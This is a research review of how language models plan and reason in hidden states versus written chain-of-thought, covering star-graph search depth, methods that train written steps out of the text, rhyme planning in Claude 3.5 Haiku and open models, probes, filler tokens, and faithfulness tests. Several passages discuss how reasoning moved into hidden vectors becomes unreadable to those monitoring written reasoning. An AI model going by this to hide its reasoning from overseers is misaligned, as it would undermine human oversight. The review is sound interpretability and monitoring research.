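Planning often means searching for a route to a goal, so trivia questions are a poor stand-in for it. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a puzzle that requires looking ahead. Several branches of equal length extend from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model is given a shuffled list of the connections, along with the centre and the far end of one branch, and must name the first point after the centre on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch before it can choose.

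Because guessing works better with fewer branches, the researchers adjusted each score for chance:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of branches. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. They credited a model with a given depth if its skill was clearly above zero for at least one number of branches. This is a generous standard, since the model could fail with every other number.

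They trained each model on puzzles of a single depth and corrected only its final answer. A model that traced four steps of a five-step branch and then went wrong got no more credit than one that guessed. The deepest puzzles that each model learned to solve were:

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
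| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The range is narrow for models of such different sizes. Larger models handled more branches but gained only a few steps of depth. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of 8 didn't help. Models typically went from near-perfect scores at one depth to chance-level scores at the next.

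Xu and colleagues' numbers mainly measure how hard it is for a model to discover a solution method when nothing rewards partial success. Other results show that they aren't limits on what a forward pass can compute. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps could only guess. In 2025, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a curriculum that mixed shallow and deep searches, and the models learned to search at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass with near-perfect accuracy. A model that has learned a short search needs only to repeat the same operation to do a longer one.

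The difficulty disappeared when the researchers trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal. These models solved 20-step puzzles, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues see this as encouraging for monitoring written reasoning, because models may have to write out any complex plan. That seems reasonable to expect of models trained in the usual way, though stronger models have come out since GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026. The results explain why long plans tend to appear in the text. They don't show that those plans belong to the character, since the same network may write out a search only because it never learned to do one without writing.

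### Training written steps out of the text

Developers can also train a model to do internally the reasoning it first did in writing. Deng and colleagues published a simple method for this in 2024. They start with a model that writes out all its steps. Then they remove some of the written steps from the training examples, train the model to answer without them, and repeat. By the end, the examples contain only questions and answers, and any reasoning the model still does happens in its hidden states.

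Xu and colleagues tried this on their small transformer. When they trained it on answers alone, it could not get beyond three steps. When they trained the same design to write out the path and then gradually removed the writing, it reached twice that depth, solving six-step puzzles perfectly with no written steps, as long as there were only two branches. The method didn't fully carry over to more complex puzzles, apparently because the model's capacity was too limited.

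COCONUT, which feeds hidden states back in as input, replaces written steps with hidden vectors instead of just deleting them. Hao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and made the replacement gradually during training. The model keeps the extra depth that writing would have given it, but nobody can read the steps.

A vector can also hold more information than a token. In the two-number puzzle, a model that writes "try 4 and 6" has committed to one pair, at least for that line. A hidden vector could represent several pairs at once, so the model could choose between them later. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave a theoretical account of such mixtures and reported gains on deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

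At Apple, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, used the same loop for a different purpose. Their method, latent lookahead, doesn't start from written reasoning at all. At chosen points in the text, the model feeds its hidden state back in several times before it writes the next token. Training pushes the first of these hidden vectors towards the next real token, the second towards the token after that, and so on. If xᵢ is the latest token and zᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th hidden vector after it, the extra training loss is

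L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(zᵢ,ⱼ → xᵢ₊ⱼ | x₁ … xᵢ, zᵢ,₁ … zᵢ,τ),

where τ is the number of hidden vectors, and the arrow means that the model should predict that token from that vector. The vectors can also draw on one another in both directions, so a guess about a later token can correct an earlier one.

Noci and colleagues explain the benefit with a small sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3. A later cell in the same row can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills the cells from left to right has to compute this before it writes anything. Latent lookahead raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.5% on 4×4 sudokus and from 12.5% to 35.5% on full 9×9 sudokus. On ProsQA, a set of reasoning questions that Hao and colleagues had used, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.8%. On mazes, it rose only from 18.5% to 21.5%. Part of the 4×4 gain comes from having more positions to compute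 at, since meaningless extra tokens raised that score to 86.0%, though they made no difference on the full sudokus.

### Whether the plan changes owner

Suppose the Assistant solves star puzzles by writing out the path from the goal back to the centre. Under the strong version of the proposal, the search is the Assistant's because it appears in the text. Developers then remove the written steps a few at a time, as Deng and colleagues did, until the Assistant gives the same answer straight away. Under the strong version, the search now belongs to the network, even though the puzzle, the answer and the Assistant's reason for giving it have not changed.

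The halfway stage is an even bigger problem for the proposal. If a model writes three steps of a six-step search and does the other three in its hidden states, a single plan falls on both sides of the line, which the proposal rules out. A defender could count each step as a separate plan, but then the search as a whole would belong to neither the character nor the model.

Such mixtures probably don't need special training. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that makes two hops per written step could reason twice as deep with the same amount of text. An ordinary line of written reasoning may therefore depend on a hop that the text leaves out. For example, "Dallas is in Texas, so Austin" leaves out the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

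A defender of the proposal could reasonably reply that Deng's training procedure preserved only the answer. Once the written steps are gone, nothing in the training requires the network to go through them internally. It may have found another method, in which case the Assistant's plan has disappeared and the network has a new one.

Several findings support this reply. In the Dallas sentence, a shortcut operated beside the two-hop route. Results on the four-hop questions suggested recall by association more than a chain of steps. Hidden vectors can hold several options at once, which text would have to list one by one. The six-step result doesn't settle which method the small transformer was using. Xu and colleagues note that with only two branches, a model can follow one outwards and, if it doesn't reach the goal, pick the other. The model had learned to write the path backwards, but it may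 have ended up using a different method when it didn't write out the steps.

However, hidden steps can closely resemble written ones. When the small transformer learned from answers alone and faced three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the centre. This suggests it was tracing the path backwards, the same method the researchers taught other models to write out. Attention patterns don't show what a network does with the information, so this evidence is not conclusive. The Dallas swap is stronger evidence, because changing the hidden "Texas" to "California" had the effect one would expect from changing the word in a written solution.

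So the defender's reply is right about some cases and probably wrong about others, depending on what happens inside a particular model. That is already a problem for the strong version, which makes the plan's owner depend only on whether the steps are written. If the defender says that the owner changed because the process changed, then the process determines the owner, and a hidden search that kept the same process would have kept the same owner. The weak version has less trouble because it leaves room for unwritten plans.

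Researchers could test the reply directly by following one model as its written steps disappear. At each stage, they would look for the missing steps in the hidden states and swap one of them, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. If the answer changed exactly as it did when they edited the same step in writing, the model would still be using the same process. It should also still make the same errors at the same kinds of steps as it did when it wrote them out.

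Even a perfect match between the written and hidden steps would show only that the same process had moved from the text into the forward pass. A test of whether the reasoning belongs to the character or the model needs a character whose beliefs affect the answers, and the models in these experiments were just completing facts and solving puzzles. Suppose Linda believes that Dallas is in Oklahoma. Reasoning in writing, she would say so and answer "Oklahoma City". If she still gave that answer without the written steps, and swapping a hidden "Oklahoma" for "California" made her say "Sacramento", her false belief would be shaping both the hidden and the written inference. It would then be hard to say that the reasoning had passed from Linda to the model. If she began to answer "Austin" instead, the defender would have the evidence that the strong version needs, because the reasoning would have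 stopped depending on Linda's beliefs when it was no longer written out.

The second result would need a control, because models often fail at reasoning steps they don't write out, for reasons unrelated to characters. The researchers would first have to check that the model could combine a false statement about Dallas with learned facts about state capitals, without writing out the intermediate step, when no character was involved.

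## Planning ahead for words not yet written

The hidden "Texas" step helps a model reach its answer, but it doesn't prepare for any words after that answer. Rhyming verse is a better place to look for planning. A poet who waits until the last word to think of "rabbit" may find that nothing in the line leads up to a rabbit, so it helps to choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

### The carrot couplet

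Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, selecting "rabbit" at the last word by combining features for the right sound and the right meaning.

Instead, the graph led back to the line break. A line break is a token, so the model computes hidden states there before it writes any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features later helped select the seventh word of the second line.

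The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The candidate also affected the words before it. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features at the line break had activated features that occur before comparisons such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed this part of the line to suit "habit".

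The researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes, but both lead sensibly to their last word. One line the researchers list as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the injected features may represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

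Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. Their substitute model may have lacked features for the other words, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan.

Because the planning features were active only at the line break, the passes that produced the rest of the line had to get the plan from the cache. One pass formed the plan and several others carried it out, so the couplet is a real example of a kind of plan that the proposal's wording leaves out.

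### A stricter standard

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025), an early version of Hanna and Ameisen's work, bases its definition of planning on the two effects seen in the couplet and requires a single representation to have both. Hanna and Ameisen call the effect on the later word forward planning and the effect on the words before it backward planning. The planned word must come at least two tokens ahead, so choosing the next word doesn't count.

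They gave models from the Qwen-3 family the unfinished sentence about the person who handles financial records, after a finished one about a biologist that made the pattern clear. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the influence ran as follows:

1. At "is", the last word of the prompt, features for "accountant" became active.
2. These activated features that promote the start of the word "accountant".
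3. Those in turn activated features that promote "an", and the model wrote "an".

The researchers tested this on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Setting the planning features to zero in cases a model had got right made it do worse on "an", and multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made it do much better. Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the models default to it without any plan.

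A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted those features again while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence goes through the features that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for their second task, in which a model must write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 2 dogs" after a subtraction. The larger models passed this task too. The smaller ones wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use its result early enough to choose the verb.

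### The same test on other models

Looking for rhyme planning in other models has produced three rather different answers.

The most positive comes from Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, who tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote first lines for ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and averaged the hidden states at the end of the lines in each family. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added a vector at a single position:

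s = 1.5 · (h̄₂ − h̄₁),

where h̄₁ and h̄₂ are the averages for the old and new rhymes. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the models managed a correct rhyme without steering.

Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model complete what remained. A prompt such as "And stood for years, enduring every" no longer shows that the line should rhyme with "brick". All 23 models still chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had already made such a rhyme more likely. In a separate test with questions, steering the models towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" changed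 the article before the answer from "an" to "a", also in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that hidden planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word may simply make the model process the line as if it had ended in "pain" instead of "brick". If the model uses that word to find a rhyme only when it needs one, the rhyme will change even though it wasn't planned in advance.

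Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied hidden states from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position.

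| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used what was stored at the line break. Replacing one layer at a time, Ma and Rui found that the last word lost its influence around layer 30, just as the line break gained it. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. When they changed only what these heads brought to the line break, the rhyme changed 57% of the time, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

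These rates come from only five pairs of lines, and the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also note that a model might respond to a state inserted at the line break without normally relying on it. Still, Maar and colleagues got the same result for Gemma 3 27B by a different method.

The most negative result comes from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, which gave the carrot line to a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The model replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last word, and no feature met the study's definition of planning. Gemma-2-2B apparently improvised its rhyme instead of planning it as Haiku did.

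The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the line because positions are numbered from zero. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote an earlier comma, which the line needed in order to include the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest.

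Hanna and Ameisen's results for couplets fall in between. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering switched it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. The model mostly began the line without a plan. Near the end of the line, other features caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

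This can be reconciled with the finding that every model prepares for its rhymes, because the tests differ. A line passes Maar and colleagues' completion test even if only its last few words lead to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also found features involved in planning over such short distances, such as writing "in the" to make room for "night". When they activated features of this kind in ordinary stories, the largest model produced the corresponding word in a coherent, suitably adapted phrase about 10% of the time. So most open models probably prepare for a rhyme shortly before it arrives, and only a few choose one at the line break. The negative results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, which are stronger than all of these models, because planning generally increased with size.

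### What probes find, and what they miss

Ma and Rui had started with probes, which suggested much more planning than there was. At the line break, a probe predicted the coming rhyme word, on average eight tokens away, far better than it predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. This difference was clear in the largest model of each family. But in Qwen and Llama, replacing the state the probe had read changed almost nothing.

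The likely reason is that the hidden state at the line break contains information from the word before it. That information includes the sound of "fright", whether or not later computation uses it, and a probe can predict "night" from the sound by doing some of the rhyming itself.

The same doubt applies to claims about whole responses. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of steps in a solution, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would take the right side on a factual claim. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.85, which fell to about 0.64 on a different set of prompts.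 The model wrote an explanation before giving each multiple-choice answer, which raises the question of whether models settle on answers before they reason in writing.

Some of this could be prediction without planning. A person can guess that a question about the causes of the First World War will get a longer answer than one about the capital of France. The hidden states might contain the features of the question that make such a guess possible without containing any decision about length. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* leaves open whether the representations influence the response.

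Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They trained similar probes, then took two prompts that had led to different animals and, in every layer, copied the hidden states at the end of one prompt into the other. If those states held the choice of animal, the second story should have featured the first story's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model, and usually the animal didn't change. The stories also showed little sign of preparation, since the adjectives in a phrase like "a small, curious fox" would suit many other animals.

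Dong and colleagues' results also bear on whether a character can report a hidden plan. They asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better, well below the probes. The proposal predicts this, but the comparison is unfair because the probes had trained on many examples with known lengths and the Assistant had not. Also, if the model doesn't use the information the probes read, there may be no plan for the Assistant to report.

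*Internal Planning in Language Models* compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much the codes revealed about later text. How far ahead this information extended depended on the task, varying between made-up grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary language. Predictions relied most on recent computation. The codes also retained information about correct continuations that the model didn't use. Like "rabbit" and "habit", these alternatives stayed available without appearing in the text. This suggests another possibility for the game of twenty questions, that a chatbot may partly represent several objects without having settled on one.

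The text a model has already written may also help it plan ahead. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) studied two models as they generated long random sequences. The hidden states held much less information about items further ahead, but this information increased as the models' own output accumulated. Eventually the hidden states predicted nearly 80% of the variation in later items for the Llama model and almost all of it for the Qwen model. The models may have been inferring a plan from what they had already written and then sticking to it. Alternatively, the sequences may have become more regular, which would make later items easier to predict without any plan.

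### How training could produce look-ahead

It may seem odd that a network trained to predict the next token should prepare for later ones. But training adds up the errors at all positions in a text, and the computation at one position affects later positions through attention. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, the training signal is

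Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position, while those with j > i adjust the current computation to help with later predictions.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations of look-ahead. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even if it has no use yet. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the current word, and this happens to be useful at later positions too. To test which explanation holds, they trained "myopic" models without the terms that reward help for later positions. If a myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, there was no need to compute anything especially for the future.

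They first built a task that does require it. At each position, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and must output

yₙ = zₙ · (sin 10xₙ₋₁ + … + sin 10xₙ₋₁₀) + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ.

The model copies the current number when the switch is 0, but needs the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is 1. A small network has trouble computing ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one as the number arrives. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the switch was 1 only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines would never be needed. Their error was 0.096, while myopic models had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

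On language, by contrast, small models about the size of GPT-2 lost little performance from myopic training, so their look-ahead was mostly a by-product of predicting the current word. The drop grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Writing "an accountant" doesn't require pre-caching, even though it meets the strict definition of planning. At "is", the representation of "accountant" already helps the network predict "an", and it can help again one word later. The representation of "rabbit" in the carrot couplet looks more like pre-caching, since it does little to help predict "His", the first word of the line. But nobody has trained a myopic version of Haiku, so this remains a guess.

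The training signal also limits janus's argument that pre-training doesn't teach a network to steer events. Pre-training does teach the network to prepare information for later words, but those words are already fixed by the training text. If the network fails to predict "an", the text supplies it anyway and the network can still predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan backwards, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen it, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. If they are right, reasoning models may plan more than the models in these experiments.

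### Whose rhyme it is

It is natural to attribute a planned rhyme to the network rather than to the character, because the candidate rhymes for the couplet about a carrot appear in hidden states at a line break, where the character isn't saying anything. Researchers can replace "rabbit" with "green" in those states, and the poem continues as though "green" had been planned from the start.

But poets also plan rhymes silently, so the "rabbit" features could be part of the network's model of a poet. They could also be a technique for producing rhymes that is unrelated to how the network represents anybody. In either case, the features would appear at the same position and respond to the same interventions, so finding the plan there doesn't show whether it belongs to the poet or the network.

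The results for base models show that the plan needn't belong to the Assistant. Base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing "an" than the chat versions. In the programming tasks, the base version of Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned for two endings at once and followed the wrong one. Suppressing the plan for the wrong ending gave the right program. Post-training seems to improve an ability that the network already had and can use for any speaker.

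None of these experiments changed the poet's beliefs. Beliefs about pronunciation would be convenient to change, because some English speakers rhyme "scone" with "gone" and others with "bone". Researchers could take a model known to use candidate rhymes, give the same first line to a character with each accent, and compare the candidates at the line break. If the candidates followed the character's accent, and swapping them changed the line, the hidden plan would depend on what the character considers a rhyme. If both characters got the same candidates and the network corrected the rhyme only at the end, the look-ahead would seem to be the network's own routine.

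The difference between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B gives the proposal some support. Both wrote an acceptable line about a carrot, and a reader couldn't tell from the lines which model had planned. So the hidden process can vary while the poet the reader sees stays much the same, which is easier to explain if that process belongs to the network. But two human poets can also write equally good couplets, one by planning and the other by luck, and we wouldn't conclude that the first poet's plan belonged to someone else.

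## How written steps and hidden states act on each other

The plan behind a rhyme lasts for one line, but written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Each token is computed in a forward pass that takes all the earlier ones as input, so text and hidden computation alternate throughout. Multiplication is an example short enough to follow from start to finish.

### A multiplication in four steps

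Suppose a model works out 347 × 28 in four written steps. The right-hand column shows what a person using ordinary carrying would do in their head before writing each step.

| Written | Not written |
|---|---|
| 28 = 20 + 8 | Deciding to split the second number |
| 347 × 20 = 6940 | 7 × 2 = 14, 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, 3 × 2 = 6, then a zero on the end |
| 347 × 8 = 2776 | 7 × 8 = 56, 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, 3 × 8 + 3 = 27 |
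| 6940 + 2776 = 9716 | 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 7 = 11, 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 |

A network may get the same digits by another method, but it has to get them without writing, because the text contains no carries. In the last step, the thousands digits are 6 and 2, but the answer starts with 9 because the hundreds digits add up to more than ten. A model that writes one digit at a time must account for the hundreds digits before it writes the 9, so it looks ahead even in the middle of written reasoning.

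Once the model has written 2776, that number becomes an input to the addition. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses such numbers. They trained a small Qwen model to multiply with every digit product written out, then changed single numbers in its working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 during 8493 × 7, the model continued with 59471 instead of 59451, as if they had changed a variable in a program. Removing words such as "carry" from the working did not hurt the model's performance.

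Some edits to the written numbers had no effect, most often because the model had learned a shortcut. When multiplying by 1, it copied the original number and ignored the altered digits.

A network can also do the whole multiplication silently. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a model with only two layers that had learned from written steps which the training gradually removed. It got every four-digit multiplication right, while the same design trained on answers alone got less than 1% right. It writes the last digit first. For 347 × 28, it would need these sums:

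units: 7×8 = 56, write 6, carry 5

tens: 4×8 + 7×2 + 5 = 51, write 1, carry 5

hundreds: 3×8 + 4×2 + 5 = 37, write 7, carry 3

thousands: 3×2 + 3 = 9, write 9

In the first layer, attention picked out pairs of digits, one from each number, and the model stored information about their products at various positions in the text. To produce each digit of the answer, the second layer retrieved the products it needed from those positions. Probes could also read the running sums, such as the 51 above, from the hidden states. Bai and colleagues did not swap one stored product for another, so the evidence that the model uses the stored products is less direct than in the Dallas experiment. But if they are right, the model passes partial products from position to position without writing them in the text.

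### Two routes between forward passes

A forward pass can affect later ones in two ways, through the token it produces and through the cache, which can hold far more data. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. A model with 60 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers can leave up to 491,520 numbers in the cache at each position, though many models store fewer to save memory.

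The token can do two things that the cache can't. First, it can record a random choice. After "28 =", the network might give "20 + 8" a 70% probability and "30 − 2" a 25% probability. Both lead to 9716. The program draws a token only after the pass has ended, so the cache at that position doesn't record which one it drew. The choice first affects the hidden states when the network takes the new token as input. This is why a private note would help a chatbot playing twenty questions.

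The second is to return a result from the last layer to the first. Information in the cache can move to later positions and higher layers by many routes. To cross m positions and climb n layers, it can take the steps in

(m + n)! / (m! n!)

different orders, which comes to 10 for two positions and three layers. None of these routes leads back down, so if the network finishes computing 2776 only in its upper layers, it has to write the number before it can use all its layers for the addition.

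The cache can also hold information that hasn't been written, such as the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the carrot line, so both the text and the cache can carry a plan forward.

Written words also influence later computation mostly through the cache. A token is a direct input only at its own position, and later positions read the keys and values computed there. Suppose researchers replaced the keys and values for 2776, in every layer, with those from a run in which the number was 2786, and recomputed everything that followed. The screen would still show 2776, but the model would be adding 2786 and should answer 9726.

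Even so, the cache contains nothing from outside the text, since the same network could rebuild it from the words.

### The formal case for writing

The theorem in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* makes the advantage of returning to the first layer precise. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal considered yes-or-no problems with an input of length n and allowed the transformer t(n) written steps. Calling the problems it can then solve CoT(t(n)), they proved that

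TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). SPACE limits the machine's memory instead. The left-hand side means that a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. If t(n) can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as efficiently solvable. Without written steps, they can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that very shallow circuits can solve. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰, but a transformer can do it with a number of written steps proportional to the number of swaps.

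The left-hand side depends on several idealisations. Each attention head must divide its attention equally among the positions it selects and ignore the rest. A position can't attend to itself. The network's normalisation step must be slightly more flexible than usual, and its numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The claim that writing adds power also relies on the unproven but widely held belief that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. There is some evidence that training can, since Li and colleagues found that written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations and repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers.

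The proof uses both routes between passes. The new token advances the machine one step, and the network must attend to earlier positions to look up what it stored there.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that multiplication lies within TC⁰, although it is much harder for transformers to learn than addition. Written steps may therefore make 347 × 28 easier for a model, but no theorem shows that the model needs them.

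### Dots instead of words

Written reasoning also gives the network more positions at which to compute. To separate this effect from that of the words themselves, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. Because the next token is always another dot, the network can't pass results back to its first layer as text.

In 2023, giving a model dots in place of written reasoning seemed to be useless. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant strings of dots up to the length of its longest written reasoning. Its accuracy didn't improve on any of eight sets of questions.

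A year later, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler dots. A small model was trained to look for three two-digit numbers in a list whose digits add to a multiple of ten in each column, such as 75, 22 and 13. Each dot can handle one pair of numbers, and the next layer can check whether the list contains a third that completes the set. With dots, the model got every answer right on problems it could not solve without them.

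The model learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions made of independent sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use them. This fits the theory, because a transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the number of dots grows as any polynomial in the length of the input. Dots allow more parallel computation, but they don't add the sequential computation that written steps can.

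Recent large models benefit from filler without any special training. On competition maths, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeating the problem several times instead worked equally well. Describing the numbers as distractors rather than extra space made no difference, so the wording of the instructions doesn't explain the gain. Unlike the numbers, repetition also lets the network process the start of the question again with the end already available.

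*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what two large open models compute at these positions. On chains of simple equations, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots before the question didn't help, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones.

They then translated the hidden states at the dots into the tokens they most resembled. If the question was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, 74 tended to be readable at the early dots, 6 at later ones, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, both atomic numbers were usually readable but the sum was not.

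Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by pairing questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied only the keys and values at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6% of pairs.

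Complete swaps were rare, perhaps because the network could still read the original question directly. But the dots were identical in both runs, so the visible text at those positions can't explain the change. The cache held a specific value, although this was an intermediate result and not a plan.

Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. With 25 dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to extend a single pass, whereas writing lets the network start again from each result.

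### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by stopping the reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer. On algebra problems, the answers with and without reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On the three easiest sets, which were mostly school science, they differed less than 10% of the time, so the model often had its answer before the reasoning was complete.

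The tasks ranked similarly when the researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. In one problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did in any other set except algebra.

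Newer reasoning models often repair mistakes instead of building on them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave nine open models problems that all of them could solve, then inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs at five points in their reasoning. Most of the models nearly always recovered. After a false rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

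Zhu's small model used the altered carry. It had learned only to follow a fixed procedure, whereas training had taught the reasoning models to check their work. Whether a written mistake affects the answer therefore depends on what the network computes after reading it.

Rewording the text without changing its mathematical content did the most consistent damage. In ordinary reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. Rewording reduced this share to about 7%, and it stayed near 8% when the original model took over again. When the rewording came early, several models then wrote about 60% less and made more errors. Adding just the word "Wait" after an interruption often helped. "Wait" raised the recovery rate by about 20 points when the interruption came early in a logic problem and was the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

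Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the reasoning made little difference, but their model's reasoning averaged only four sentences, so there was little checking that rewording could remove. In long reasoning, the tone of the text apparently affects how carefully the network continues.

Von Recum and colleagues also kept the written reasoning but switched models about a third of the way through, after an interruption. QwQ-32B reliably finished the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 97.1% of problems, compared with 99.3% when continuing its own. The smaller model did so on 65.3% of problems when continuing its own reasoning and 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's.

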